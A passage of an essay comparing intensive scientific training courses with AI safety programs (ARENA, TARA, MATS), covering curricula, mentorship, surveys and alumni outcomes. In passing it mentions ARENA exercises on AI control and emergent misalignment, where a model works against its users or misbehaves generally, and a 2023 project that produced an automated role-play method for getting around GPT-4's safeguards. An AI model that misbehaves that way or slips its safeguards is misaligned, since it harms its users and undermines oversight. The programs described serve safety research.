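### Shared hardware at Telluride

Neuromorphic engineers build circuits that imitate the way nerve cells process signals. Since 1994, many of them have met with neuroscientists and computer scientists for about three weeks in the summer in Telluride, Colorado. Several dozen people attend. They hear lectures but spend much of their time on group projects, often with chips and robots that different laboratories have brought. Senior researchers stay in town and work on the projects too.

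Many of the chips use the same signal format, called address-event representation. Whenever an artificial nerve cell fires, the chip sends out that cell's number, and any other chip that uses the format can receive it. This lets a group connect one laboratory's artificial retina to another's processor within days. The format is a narrower agreement than the phage treaty because it doesn't fix which chip or task a group uses, so two groups can join their hardware and still be unable to compare their results.

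The projects can also go beyond the hardware. A group that formed at the 2012 workshop found, and later published, a way to tell from a person's brain waves which of two competing voices they were listening to.

### One protocol at more than 150 colleges

SEA-PHAGES (Science Education Alliance-Phage Hunters Advancing Genomics and Evolutionary Science) shares its subject with the phage course but almost nothing else. Its students are mostly first-year undergraduates who live at home or on their own campuses and spend about four hours a week on it. The program began with 12 colleges in 2008 and had reached more than 150 colleges and over 35,000 students by 2022, according to *Publishing student-led discoveries in genetics* (Heller and Sivanathan, 2022).

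Everyone follows the same ten-step protocol, which usually takes two terms. In the first term, each student collects soil or compost, extracts phages from it, mixes them with bacteria and looks for plaques. The student then purifies one phage, names it and isolates its DNA. Most colleges ship the DNA to the University of Pittsburgh for sequencing over the winter. In the second term, students locate the genes in one or two of their class's phages and compare them with known ones.

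The program also has a standard organism. Its lead scientist, Graham Hatfull, explains in *Wildy Prize Lecture, 2020–2021* (Hatfull, 2021) that most of the phages come from a single strain of *Mycobacterium smegmatis*, a fast-growing and harmless relative of the bacterium that causes tuberculosis. The phage treaty fixed both the host and the viruses, whereas SEA-PHAGES mostly fixes the host and has every student look for a new virus.

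This has produced a collection of over 20,400 phages, almost 4,000 of which have annotated genomes. The common host also makes some experiments easy, such as testing whether a dormant phage protects its host against other phages. A researcher grows two versions of the strain, one with the dormant phage and one without, then tests a panel of other phages on both. If an unrelated phage makes far fewer plaques on the version with the dormant phage, the dormant phage probably carries a defense. The test works because every phage in the panel can infect the same strain, which Hatfull counts as a direct benefit of the common host. His group has found several such defenses, as well as a gene in the phage Tweety that counteracts the defenses of two others, Phrann and MichelleMyBell.

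Dormant phages were the subject that researchers using the T phages had overlooked, so a new standard evidently doesn't have to cause the same neglect, though it can still exclude some phages. Students find their phages by looking for plaques, so a phage that makes none under the standard conditions will never enter the collection.

The program runs without resident experts. About 30% of the colleges do no research, and instructors need no background in phages because the central staff provide training and support. An instructor sees the students every week but may be learning the subject alongside them. This works partly because the techniques are simple and thousands of people have already used the protocol. It would be much harder in a field where the method still changes every few months.

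Unlike the more famous courses, SEA-PHAGES also has a comparison group. Heller and Sivanathan of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which supports the program, report that SEA-PHAGES students are significantly more likely to persist in science than peers who take traditional laboratory courses. Students who choose a research course may be keener to begin with, but the program doesn't select students by their grades, so selection is a smaller problem than it is for a course that turns most applicants away. SEA-PHAGES aims to keep undergraduates in science, which is a more modest goal than preparing people to lead a new field, and a format that achieves one may fail at the other.

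### Ten years of synthetic biology at Cold Spring Harbor

Cold Spring Harbor's course in synthetic biology, the design of new functions for living cells, began in 2013 and is much better documented than the phage course was at the same age. It lasts two weeks and takes 16 students. After four introductory classes in the first week, students choose two research projects and spend three days on each, working in a new group each time. The projects come from the instructors' laboratories. Three to five instructors run the course each year, but teaching assistants, usually their graduate students or postdoctoral researchers, do most of the direct teaching.

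In one exercise, every student receives the same ring of DNA, which makes *E. coli* glow a moderate green. Each student may order up to five short pieces of DNA to modify the ring, and has three or four days to produce the brightest bacteria they can. Because everyone starts from the same DNA, the class can compare strategies directly.

Much of the other work uses a "cell-free" mixture, which contains the machinery that cells use to make proteins but no living cells. Students add DNA and get a result in hours instead of days, so they can correct a mistake and try again before the two-week course ends. This speed probably matters as much as any feature of the timetable.

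Haynes and colleagues followed up the 143 people who took the course between 2013 and 2023, mainly through LinkedIn and university websites. The course did not run in 2020 or 2021, and nine classes of 16 would make 144, so the review seems to cover practically everyone. Of the alumni, 43 took jobs in industrial biotechnology and 16 became university faculty. Most stayed in fields related to synthetic biology. Haynes and colleagues have taught the course. They concede that many alumni were already interested in the subject, and they have no figures for similar applicants who were turned down.

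Published work gives more direct evidence. Experiments from the 2013 course led to a paper on how quickly RNA circuits respond. A topic from the 2015 course led one student to a test for contaminants in water. In 2017, two instructors, Vincent Noireaux and Chase Beisel, used the course to try the gene-editing system CRISPR in the cell-free mixture, and the work became their first joint publication. The course may create ties among teachers as well as students. Some former teaching assistants have also returned as instructors.

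### What a few famous courses can show

The table grades the six courses on the tests from the first section. The grades for Physiology cover its form since 2004, and those for Les Houches cover its early years.

| Course | Shared core method | Standard experimental system | Hands-on practice | Mentor in residence | Cohort bonds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physiology, Woods Hole | Present | Absent | Present | Present | Present |
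| Les Houches | Partial | Absent | Absent | Present | Partial |
| Moore School | Present | Partial | Absent | Partial | Partial |
| Telluride | Partial | Partial | Present | Present | Partial |
| SEA-PHAGES | Present | Present | Present | Partial | Partial |
| Synthetic biology | Present | Partial | Present | Present | Present |

Some grades were close calls. SEA-PHAGES students and faculty have published almost 150 short papers together, but these report the coursework and don't show that anyone stayed in touch. At the Moore School, several of the main lecturers had left the university and came back to teach, and it is unclear how much time they spent with participants outside the sessions.

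All six courses gave participants some common teaching and some regular contact with people who knew the subject. The two lecture courses had no experiments. A standard experimental system was the rarest feature, and only SEA-PHAGES has one in full. Its rarity should lower our confidence that a course needs one to succeed, but it is weak evidence about whether a field benefits from one, since most of these courses drew on fields that already had standard organisms or could check results on paper.

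The table is better evidence that a feature was unnecessary than that it helped. One clear success without a feature is enough to show that the feature isn't strictly necessary. Les Houches succeeded without experiments, so they aren't strictly necessary, at least in theoretical physics. But a feature's presence in nearly every famous course is poor evidence that it helped. Suppose that organizers start 100 courses, 90 with mentors in residence and 10 without, and that one course in ten becomes famous whatever it does. There will be about ten famous courses, and nine of them will have had mentors in residence, even though the mentors made no difference. To learn from those nine whether mentors helped, we would need to know about the 81 courses that had mentors and didn't become famous.

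Courses that had only some of the features tend to be forgotten. Nishi (2016) credits the intensive courses at Cold Spring Harbor, the Jackson Laboratory and Woods Hole with a strong record of producing leaders in biomedical science. That may well be right, but people remember these courses because of the leaders. A course that ran for two summers and had no effect on anyone's career is unlikely to get an anniversary review. The people behind successful courses also shape how those courses are remembered. Verschueren remarks that Les Houches has a mythology, which Morette consciously built.

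Even with perfect records, these six courses and the phage course would be too few to show which features mattered. Five features that can each be present or absent give 32 combinations, and there are only seven courses. The courses also differ in ways the table leaves out, such as funding, the fame of the host institution and how ready the field was for progress. The Moore School, for example, would probably have had an eager audience in 1946 however it taught.

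A historian could do better by starting from complete lists of courses. Cold Spring Harbor now offers 30 advanced courses, and its annual reports should show which earlier ones it dropped. Comparing the dropped courses with the surviving ones would include the failures while holding the institution roughly constant. It would still be hard to tell a bad course from one that closed because universities had begun teaching its subject, as happened with the basic courses at Les Houches.

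## ARENA: a common curriculum taught through exercises

Of the three alignment programs, ARENA is the most like the phage course, because everyone learns the same techniques by using them. It also draws people from other fields. The 26 participants who finished the eighth course, ARENA 8.0, had backgrounds that included epidemiology, neuroscience and particle physics. Twelve had a doctorate or were working on one, and eight had already worked or done research in AI safety.

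### The bootcamp it grew out of

The format is older than ARENA. Redwood Research and Lightcone Infrastructure's *Apply to the ML for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB) in Berkeley* invited about 20 people to a three-week course in January 2022, taught by engineers from alignment organizations. The 28 people who took part built well-known AI models from scratch, including the early language models BERT and GPT-2.

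Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, who designed the curriculum with Ned Ruggeri, explained the format in Redwood's *Apply to the second ML for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB 2) in Berkeley*. He thought students learn much faster by implementing small things than by reading papers or trying to reproduce whole ones, because they find out sooner whether they are right. Some participants were surprised that the main curriculum contained so little about alignment. Shlegeris answered that alignment research on ML systems takes basically the same skills as understanding those systems in general.

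Redwood Research ran MLAB again in August 2022 and then had no plans for another, but ARENA kept much of the material in use. According to O'Rourke and McDougall, the curriculum for the second ARENA course, in 2023, drew on MLAB, exercises by the researcher Jacob Hilton, and feedback on the first ARENA. In *How ARENA course material gets made*, Callum McDougall, who founded ARENA, writes that most of the curriculum's first chapter was based on the MLAB exercises.

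### Five weeks and one day

ARENA 8.0 ran from May 25 to June 26, 2026. The table shows its timetable, how long participants thought each subject would have taken them to learn alone, and how many of the 26 chose that subject as their favorite part.

| Dates | Subject | What participants do | Weeks to learn alone | Favorite of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 25–29 | Neural networks (optional) | Build and train small networks | 2.6 | 5 |
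| June 1–5 | Transformers and interpretability | Build a language model and examine its internal computations | 2.4 | 9 |
| June 8–12 | Reinforcement learning | Train programs by trial and error, then apply similar methods to language models | 3.3 | 8 |
| June 15–19 | Evaluations | Write tests for language models and build AI agents | 1.3 | 1 |
| June 22–26 | Projects and careers | Carry out a short research project | – | 3 |

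A transformer is the design behind nearly all current language models. Only two people skipped the optional week.

An ARENA day lasts from 10 a.m. to 6 p.m., according to *A Proposal for a Better ARENA*, whose author has been both a participant and a teaching assistant. The day starts with a lecture, and then participants work in pairs through a notebook, a document that mixes explanations with gaps where they write code. Automatic tests check many of the answers.

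In pair programming, two people work on one piece of code and take turns writing it. *How to work through the ARENA program on your own* notes that when one is stuck, the other often knows how to continue, and warns solo learners to expect longer struggles. If neither knows, they can call a teaching assistant through the course's chat system. At the end of the day everyone fills in a two-minute form, and an algorithm uses their answers about the pairing to choose partners who should work well together.

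ARENA found that participants disagreed more about pair programming than about anything else in the course, although many called it the most valuable part. About ten of the 26 criticized the morning lectures, mostly for being rushed, and about as many praised them.

Few participants finish all the material. The interpretability week contains about nine days of it, and some participants in 2026 got only halfway. The former teaching assistant recalls that the last three days of that week had five or six long notebooks, and that one recommendation was to try two and continue with the better one. So participants learn the foundations together but may study different advanced topics.

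### Finding an induction head

One exercise from the interpretability week is to find an "induction head" in a small language model. Transformers contain many attention heads, components that bring forward information from earlier positions in the text. An induction head helps the model continue patterns that have appeared before. If a text has mentioned "Ada Lovelace" and the latest word is "Ada", the head retrieves what followed "Ada" last time and makes the model more likely to predict "Lovelace" next.

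Participants use TransformerLens, a software library for reading and changing a model's internal values. A typical version of the search goes like this:

1. Pick 50 tokens at random (tokens are the small pieces of text that a model reads) and repeat them in the same order, which makes a text of 100 tokens. Grammar and general knowledge are no help with random tokens, so the model can predict them only by noticing the repetition.
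2. Measure how well the model predicts each token. The usual measure is the loss, −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, blind guessing gives a loss of ln(50,000) ≈ 10.8. If the loss stays at least that high in the first half and falls sharply from token 52 on, the model is copying.
3. Look for the head responsible. Token 60 is the same as token 10, so at position 60 an induction head should attend to position 11, which holds the token that came next last time. That is 49 positions back, and the distance is the same throughout the second half.
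4. Switch off the best candidate by setting its output to zero, and measure the loss again. If the loss rises in the second half but hardly changes in the first, the head was helping the model copy.

Step 3 gives each head a score. If *A*(*i*, *j*) is the share of attention that the head at position *i* gives to position *j*, the score is the average over the second half:

score = [*A*(51, 2) + *A*(52, 3) + … + *A*(100, 51)] ÷ 50

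A head that spread its attention evenly would score about 0.014, while a perfect induction head would score 1.

The token at position 11 differs from the one at position 60, so the induction head relies on another head in an earlier layer to find position 11. The earlier head looks one position back and adds a record of the previous token to each position. Position 11 therefore holds a record of the token at position 10, and the induction head searches for a record that matches its current token. *ARENA week 4 • Intro to Mech Interp*, a guide to the notebook, treats attention patterns only as clues. Participants need to examine the model's weights to establish the mechanism.

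Like the heavy dilution in the one-step growth experiment, the random tokens are meant to rule out other explanations for what the researcher sees. Participants also learn to predict a result before measuring it and to test a suspected cause by removing it. *Find the induction heads in GPT-2* reports that a similar exercise took one learner around eight hours, most of them spent on ARENA's material.

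### Why the curriculum keeps changing

McDougall thinks exercises beyond the foundations should cover active areas of research. He left out causal tracing, a technique for locating where a model stores a fact, partly because few people were still developing it. To write a new set, he usually starts from existing code and spends an intense weekend reproducing a paper's main results. He then divides the work into exercises that each test one idea and adds hints where he got stuck.

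ARENA expects leading techniques in AI safety to become obsolete within months. After ARENA 7.0, which ran in January and February 2026, it made its largest curriculum expansion yet. It added a chapter that covers subjects such as emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad behavior starts to behave badly in general. It also added exercises to the evaluations week on AI control, the study of how to use a model safely even if it may be working against its users. Participants in ARENA 8.0 liked both additions, and their requests for the next version included training in agentic coding.

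ARENA has also dropped material. The 2023 course spent four days on training models across many processors, but participants gave that chapter lower ratings, and O'Rourke and McDougall decided to cut it and move its most important parts elsewhere. They attributed much of the difference in ratings to fewer people having tested the later chapters. A curriculum that changes every few months will always contain new exercises that few people have tested. In 2026, participants found the evaluations exercises less polished than earlier ones, and some of the exercise sets in the new chapter took longer than a day.

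The foundations have changed much less. Someone who attended MLAB in 2022 and someone who attended ARENA in 2026 would both have built GPT-2. All the cohorts learn the same basic techniques, while the advanced exercises are updated to keep up with the research. This is probably the right arrangement for a field whose methods are still changing.

### What the surveys can show

ARENA evaluates its courses mainly by asking participants to rate themselves from 1 (complete beginner) to 10 (complete expert), before the first day and again on the last. The table gives the averages for the 29 participants in ARENA 7.0 and the 26 in ARENA 8.0. A circuit is a group of components that perform a task together, like the two heads above. PPO is a widely used reinforcement learning method.

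| Self-rating | 7.0 before | 7.0 after | 8.0 before | 8.0 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 3.7 | 7.0 | 3.7 | 6.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 4.0 | 7.0 | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| Evaluations | 4.5 | 7.9 | 3.7 | 7.3 |
| Identifying a circuit | 4.2 | 8.7 | 4.3 | 7.9 |
| Building a PPO agent | 5.5 | 9.0 | 2.9 | 7.6 |
| Designing an evaluation | 6.4 | 9.3 | 5.0 | 8.1 |

The ratings are good evidence that participants felt more capable, and they may help ARENA decide which weeks to improve, but they don't reliably measure how much anyone learned. Beginners don't know what an expert can do, so they may use the scale differently after five weeks. When ARENA asked the 8.0 participants, most thought their first ratings were about right, but a significant minority said they had underestimated themselves. For those people, the real gain was smaller than the ratings suggest. The questions about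 specific tasks are more informative, because "Can I build this?" is easier to answer accurately than "How good am I at reinforcement learning?"

The surveys have no comparison group, but participants estimated how long they would have needed to learn the same material alone. For ARENA 8.0, the average was 9.6 weeks, summed across four subjects. The course taught these subjects in four weeks, so by their estimates it was about 2.4 times as fast. However, none of them had tried learning the material alone. One participant thought speed was irrelevant and that the main benefit was that ARENA "provided the structure and motivation for it to actually happen".

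A large gain in self-ratings can be misleading. In the evaluations week, self-ratings rose by 3.6 points, more than in interpretability or reinforcement learning, yet participants thought they could have learned the material alone in 1.3 weeks, and only one liked that week best. They may have improved a lot at something that was fairly easy to learn.

Comparing the two courses doesn't reveal much about the new curriculum either. Average enjoyment fell from 9.7 to 8.8, while the rating for teaching fell only from 8.9 to 8.7. The new exercises may have contributed, but ARENA 8.0 participants also slept in rooms without air conditioning during several heatwaves and worked in a more crowded office.

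A direct test of skill would help. In 2023, O'Rourke and McDougall proposed finding a measure other than self-reports for the open-ended exercises and judging final projects on criteria such as originality and depth of understanding. ARENA could also give participants the same kind of timed task on the first and last days. It already writes automatic tests for many exercises, so this shouldn't take much work.

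Career outcomes at the end of the course are no substitute, because many of them did not result from it. Six ARENA 8.0 participants had found their jobs before the course began. Another six were in hiring processes when it ended, but only two of those processes came about because of the course. Similarly, eight ARENA 5.0 participants finished with confirmed offers, but most of them already had those offers at the start.

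Selection makes the outcomes even harder to interpret. ARENA gives two figures for the number of people it selected for 8.0, 30 and 35. Since 27 people started and ARENA says eight could not come, 35 fits better. James Hindmarch, who leads the program, wrote in reply to *A Proposal for a Better ARENA* that an unpublished analysis had found an effect of attending on people near the admission cut-off. He added that having ARENA on their CVs could explain the effect. Publishing the analysis would still be useful, because people near the cut-off are much more alike than participants and rejected applicants in general.

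### Whether exercises prepare people for research

*A Proposal for a Better ARENA*, written by someone who is now a research manager at MATS, argues that the exercises train the wrong skills. They are small and have a known answer, whereas a researcher has to choose the question, design the experiment and decide what to do when the result is unclear. It proposes making the existing notebooks an entry requirement and spending four weeks on one-week research projects.

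Another former participant, who had since completed MATS, agreed. This person said that solving the exercises had not made them a noticeably better researcher, and that the most valuable gains were confidence, friendships and exposure to people in the field. Hindmarch accepted that four weeks of projects might well do more for people who already knew the material. But he doubted that enough people would learn the material on their own, and he noted that many other programs already offer research projects.

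Hindmarch's argument is stronger on ARENA's place among other programs, because participants who want research experience can apply to MATS next, but there are few other places to practice the basic techniques full-time. The critics are still right that doing exercises is not the same as doing research. Several phage students stayed on to do their own projects, while ARENA gives participants a week for theirs, plus a hackathon in 2026, and several people wanted more time.

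Several participants in the 2023 course kept working on their projects long after it ended. One of that year's projects produced an automated method for getting around the safeguards of GPT-4 and other models by having the models play a character.

### Teaching assistants and visiting researchers

ARENA takes place at the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), a shared office in Shoreditch. ARENA lists Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behavior, and BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses, among the organizations based there. People on other fellowships also use the building. Many participants in ARENA 8.0 said they learned most about the wider field over lunch and dinner, although four said the crowded office made it hard to concentrate.

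Participants get their daily help from teaching assistants. In 2026 David Quarel led a small team, and Nicky Pochinkov was there every week. Participants praised their patience and command of the material. Their job is to explain exercises that ARENA has already written, which is different from advising someone on an open research question.

Senior researchers mostly come as visitors. ARENA 8.0 had at least two guest talks a week, from speakers such as Arthur Conmy of Google DeepMind, Jordan Taylor of the UK AI Security Institute and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo. Visitors can describe how their organizations choose projects, but they usually aren't there to help when a participant's experiment fails the next day. McDougall comes closest to Delbrück's role in the phage course, since he works at Google DeepMind and also took turns as a teaching assistant.

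### The same material on Saturdays

TARA is a rough test of whether ARENA's material has to be taught in a residential course. Its first round ran in Sydney and Melbourne from March to May 2025. Participants met in their own city on Saturdays from 9:30 to 5:00 for a lecture followed by pair programming, and studied for about another three and a half hours during the week. One teaching assistant helped both groups remotely.

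TARA covered about one day of ARENA's curriculum each Saturday. At that rate the full five-week curriculum would have taken 25 Saturdays, so the organizers left out reinforcement learning and kept the last three Saturdays for projects. Nineteen of the 21 participants finished, which is a high completion rate for a part-time course, especially one that accepted nearly half of its 46 applicants without interviews. A refundable deposit of A$150 may have helped. On average, participants estimated their chance of completing the ARENA curriculum on their own at only 42%.

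This suggests that people can learn a good part of the material without living near the course, as long as they have a fixed time, a partner and someone to answer questions. Pairing was harder, though. TARA changed the pairs every week so that participants would meet one another, and some felt held back by differences in skill.

The larger loss was contact with the field. The organizers concluded that they had given graduates too little support and too few connections, and they wanted to add research talks and introductions to researchers. ARENA's participants get much of this over lunch at LISA. Residence may therefore affect whom people meet more than how well they learn to program.

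TARA has followed its graduates for longer than ARENA's end-of-course surveys cover. According to TARA's *One week left* (2026), nine of the 15 graduates it tracked had found a fellowship or a job in AI safety within a year. If the other four of its 19 graduates had found neither, the share would be 47% instead of 60%. TARA has no figures for similar people who didn't take the course.

The first round cost A$899 per participant, but TARA's *Widening AI safety's talent pipeline* notes that the organizers were volunteers or had funding from other grants, so the full cost was much higher. The program has grown quickly. *Yanni Kyriacos's quick takes* reports about 75 accepted participants in six cities for the first round of 2026.

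### ARENA's grades

| Feature | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Shared core method | Present | Participants learn the same foundations in the same order |
| Standard experimental system | Partial | They share notebooks, models and tools such as Inspect, a library for evaluations, but outside groups have no agreement to use them |
| Hands-on practice | Present | Everyone writes and runs code on most days |
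| Mentor in residence | Partial | Teaching assistants are there daily, but most senior researchers only visit |
| Cohort bonds | Partial | Some alumni return to teach or advise, but there is little public evidence of lasting collaboration |

The grade for mentors is generous. Without McDougall's turns as a teaching assistant it would be closer to "absent".

The evidence on cohort bonds is mostly about alumni who come back. Liza Tennant, who took ARENA 5.0, gave a talk in the reinforcement learning week of 8.0, and other alumni gave participants individual career advice. Housing may affect these bonds more than anything in the timetable. The 7.0 participants all lived in one building near LISA and said this helped them get to know each other. The 8.0 participants travelled 40 minutes each way, and several thought living closer would have brought the group together. ARENA now plans to give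 more weight to distance when choosing housing.

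## MATS: research apprenticeship under many mentors

Each MATS fellow spends the program on an open question, with advice from a researcher who works on similar ones, whereas ARENA's exercises have known answers. MATS warns applicants that they may not enjoy the program if they mainly want a structured curriculum or tightly scoped tasks.

### Tracks, streams and money

MATS added an autumn cohort in 2026. The first one lasted 10 weeks and ended on December 4. The summer 2026 cohort lasted 12 weeks, as will the one that starts in January 2027.

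According to MATS's *Autumn 2026*, the program has seven tracks: empirical research, theory, strategy and forecasting, policy and governance, systems security, biosecurity, and founding and field-building. The last two were new that autumn. Within a track, fellows join a stream, which is one or more mentors with their own research agenda. Mentors and applicants rank each other, and a matching process gives each successful applicant a single offer. MATS picks its mentors partly to cover a range of research directions, in case some fail.

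Streams differ in who chooses the project. The mentors of a cybersecurity stream assign one and let the fellow decide how to carry it out. A mentor at Google DeepMind proposes about five and lets fellows choose, while a biosecurity mentor lets them define their own. Methods also differ. MATS says that fellows in the empirical track, its largest, train, fine-tune and measure real models. In an agent foundations stream, fellows use philosophy and mathematics to work out when people would be justified in trusting an AI system, and they may never run an experiment.

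For winter 2027, MATS offers fellows a stipend of $6,400 a month and pays for their housing, meals and travel. It also gives them a budget for compute, the rented processor time needed for experiments on language models. This budget is up to $8,000 a month, or up to $16,000 in technical streams, which is two and a half times the stipend.

All fellows write a research plan about midway through the program and present their results at the end. MATS uses mentors' endorsements and a blind review of this work to decide who gets a funded extension of 6 to 12 months. In recent cohorts it accepted about 80% of the fellows who applied for one. In January 2026 it reported that about three-quarters of all fellows continued, and that extensions made up around 60% of the total time people spent in the program. Most of the apprenticeship therefore happens after the residential part, when fellows may work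 from Berkeley, London or home and are expected to manage their own research.

### How much time mentors give

A research manager in MATS's London office says fellows and mentors meet for 30 minutes a week by default. MATS's *Frequently asked questions* promises at least an hour, and its *Program Overview* from 2025 gave one to two hours. Mentors set their own schedules, which vary widely, so these figures conflict less than they seem to. The table shows some of the arrangements and the total meeting time each would provide over 12 weeks.

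| Arrangement | Scheduled time per week | Over 12 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Default, according to the research manager | 30 minutes | 6 hours |
| Alex Turner's stream | About 45 minutes, plus a team lunch | 9 hours, without the lunches |
| MATS's stated minimum | 1 hour | 12 hours |
| Neel Nanda's stream | 1.5 hours, shared by two fellows | 18 hours |
| Alignment Research Center | 1 hour, often 2 to 3 | 12 to 36 hours |
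| Agent foundations stream | 1 hour alone, plus 2 hours in a group | 36 hours |

Mentors and fellows also communicate outside scheduled meetings, through messages, comments on drafts and calls that fellows arrange when they are stuck. Most mentors promise to answer messages within a day or two. In a MATS survey at the end of the winter 2023–24 program, fellows reported that their mentor spent a median of two hours and a mean of three hours communicating with them in an average week, so a few fellows must have had much more time than the rest.

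MATS publishes no figures on how often mentors work on site, but what it does publish suggests large differences. Fellows at the Alignment Research Center work in its offices. Others choose London to be near their mentor. Turner and Alex Cloud advertise their joint stream by contrasting it with "a half-hour call with a remote mentor once a week", so some applicants must have had reason to expect that arrangement. Turner works at Google DeepMind and Cloud at Anthropic. Most mentors have full-time jobs like theirs, and fellows work around those jobs.

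In the winter 2023–24 survey, 95% of mentors said that taking on one more fellow would have slowed their own projects. Teaching also slowed Delbrück's research, but his course took up only three weeks of the summer.

### Contact hours in 1945 and now

The phage students of 1945 had 18 half-days of class, with three teachers for six students. Suppose that a half-day lasted three and a half hours, that all three teachers attended every session, and that they divided their attention evenly:

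time in the room with teachers = 18 × 3.5 = 63 hours

each student's share of a teacher's time = 63 × 3 ÷ 6 = 31.5 hours

A MATS fellow with the default 30 minutes a week gets 6 hours in total, about a fifth of the phage students' 31.5 hours. The weekly difference is larger, because the phage students got theirs over three weeks, at 10.5 hours a week.

But these figures overstate the phage course's advantage. Two of the three teachers were Delbrück's assistants, and each student's share of Delbrück's own time was 63 ÷ 6 = 10.5 hours, between the MATS default of 6 and the stated minimum of 12. If the teachers skipped the nine discussion sessions, every figure for 1945 halves. And if fellows get the two hours a week that the median fellow reported, their total over 12 weeks is 24 hours, not far below the phage course's 31.5. A fellow may well get as much of a senior researcher's time as a phage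 student did.

The bigger difference is that MATS fellows can wait longer for feedback. A phage student who botched a dilution had a teacher in the room, while a MATS fellow can make a mistake the day after a meeting and build on it for most of a week. One fellow in Turner and Cloud's stream presented results every Thursday in the winter of 2026, and sometimes learned then that a whole day's work could never have succeeded.

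Some of that delay is useful. A phage student was learning a known technique, so quick correction was nearly always good. A fellow is also supposed to learn when to drop an idea and what to try next, and a mentor at the next desk might make those decisions for them. This is a better reason to leave fellows alone for a day than for a week, and it is no reason to delay help with a bug in the code.

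### Research managers, peers and daily life

Research managers give fellows some support between meetings with their mentors. MATS tried out the role in autumn 2023 with Ethan Perez, one of its mentors. Each week, a staff member asked each of Perez's fellows about progress, bottlenecks, computing needs and feedback for Perez, then summarized the answers in a report. Perez said these reports provided almost all of the value of his own check-ins with fellows.

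A typical manager now meets each fellow for about half an hour a week and may spend another hour on follow-up, such as commenting on drafts or fixing equipment problems. This can total about 90 minutes, three times the default 30 minutes that a fellow spends in meetings with the mentor. Managers also help fellows decide what to ask, so that they use the short mentor meeting for questions only the mentor can answer.

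Fellows can also be franker with a manager than with a mentor. Mentors have a say in who gets an extension, so a struggling fellow has a reason to hide problems from them.

In winter 2023–24, the median fellow and the median mentor each said they had accomplished 10% more because of research management. The median fellow said the meetings were worth as much to them as a $1,000 grant, and the median mentor said $3,000. These figures are guesses about how the same people would have done without a manager. Four in ten mentors thought their manager would benefit from more research experience, which is one reason not to count managers as mentors in residence.

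Fellows share an office, meals and housing, and in most streams they can discuss a problem with someone working on a related one. The fellow in Turner and Cloud's stream had met nearly everyone in Berkeley by the third week. Conversations at dinner kept this fellow from pursuing two ideas that other researchers were already working on but had not yet published. Someone working alone would have found out months later from the papers.

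The same account shows what fellows learn without a curriculum. The fellow had never used a GPU, the kind of processor that runs language models, and tried several ways of setting up experiments before finding one that worked well. At first the fellow left experiments running on two GPUs overnight. The fellow then realized that 32 GPUs could do the same 16 processor-hours of work in 30 minutes for about the same money, so results could arrive before lunch instead of the next morning. Each fellow in that cohort had a budget of about $1,000 a week. The fellow and a teammate asked for $3,000 more, and a few others doing reinforcement learning spent over $40,000 in three months.

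This fellow worked from about 9 a.m. until 11 p.m. or midnight on weekdays, with breaks, and thought most others worked 10 to 12 hours. Many of them later said their days were shorter. MATS made long hours easier by having meals delivered and by letting fellows live and work on one campus, a converted inn called Lighthaven. Later cohorts will be elsewhere, and ARENA's experience with housing suggests the move could weaken the cohort if fellows live far apart.

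### What fellows and alumni report

MATS has surveyed its participants in more detail than most programs. Its retrospective on the winter 2023–24 program covers a cohort of 63 fellows. On average, they rated their mentorship 8.1 out of 10, and 38% called it the most valuable part of the program. Half of the rest chose their peers.

MATS fellows also rated their own abilities at the start and end of the program. On a 10-point scale, the average gain was 1.5 points for technical skill and 1.4 for research taste (the ability to judge which questions to pursue and when to change direction). ARENA participants report gains of about three points, but the two programs ask about different things. MATS defines a 10 in technical skill as world class, and many of its fellows arrive with research experience, so a smaller gain doesn't mean that they learned less.

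That winter, mentors thought that 77% of the 56 fellows they evaluated could publish a first-author paper at a top conference within a year if they wanted to, and that 16% could found a new safety research organization. These optimistic assessments are weak evidence because they were predictions by the people who had chosen the fellows.

In 2024 MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programs, which ran between the winter of 2021–22 and the summer of 2023. It received 72 responses, a rate of 46%. Of the respondents, 82% said their peers had provided a significant part of the value or the most valuable part, and 72% said so of mentorship, a difference of about seven people. This is consistent with the earlier result, because a fellow can consider mentorship the best part and still value peers highly. Alumni who got less from mentorship generally had mentors who were inexperienced or had very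 little time.

Of the 72 alumni who answered the survey, about half (49%) were working or interning in alignment or the related field of AI control, and another 29% were doing alignment research independently. Together that is 78%, or 56 people, but 54% of the roughly 157 alumni didn't answer, and those who had left the field probably had less reason to. If none of the nonrespondents were still in the field, the true share would be 36%. It is surely higher, but we can't tell from the survey by how much.

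About 68% of respondents had published alignment research, most often as a post on the online forum LessWrong. A few thought MATS had set them back. One said an engineering job would have taught them more engineering, and another said MATS had made them feel they didn't belong in the field.

More recent figures lack a sample size or response rate. In January 2026, MATS reported that about 80% of alumni worked directly in AI safety or security. Its newer figure of 75% may cover a different group or use a different definition, so the drop may not reflect a real change. Citations have grown faster than publications. In January, fellows had co-authored over 160 papers with 7,800 citations. By autumn, MATS counted over 215 publications with 17,000 citations, and 59 of those publications had at least 59 citations each. Citations measure attention, and a few popular papers can account for much of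 the total.

An outside estimate is close to MATS's own. For *Where do AI Safety Fellows go*, Christopher Clay looked up 647 former fellows from nine programs on LinkedIn, including 218 from MATS. Overall, about 80% seemed to be still working in AI safety. Clay produced this figure quickly, partly with AI tools and without a formal definition of safety work, and considers it only a rough indication. Using LinkedIn also adds bias, because people who have left the field may not list the fellowship.

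We can't tell from these numbers how many alumni would have entered the field anyway, given how MATS selects them. But MATS did ask its winter 2023–24 fellows what they would most likely have done that winter without the program. The most common answer, at 24%, was independent alignment research without a mentor, and another 13% said they would have done alignment research with a mentor. For those people, MATS probably changed the quality or speed of their research more than their choice of career.

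### Organizations that began in a cohort

The best evidence of lasting ties is the number of organizations that alumni have started. MATS says about 10% of its alumni have co-founded a safety organization or research team, and it counts more than 30 such groups.

Marius Hobbhahn, who now runs Apollo Research, was a fellow in the winter of 2022–23. In a testimonial published by MATS, he writes that Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS". His reason, which would also apply to other programs, is that founders need to know and trust each other before they commit to years of joint work. At MATS they could watch each other do research and find out who shared their aims, without promising anything. A two-day conference could hardly offer this, and a course of exercises might show only who is pleasant to work with.

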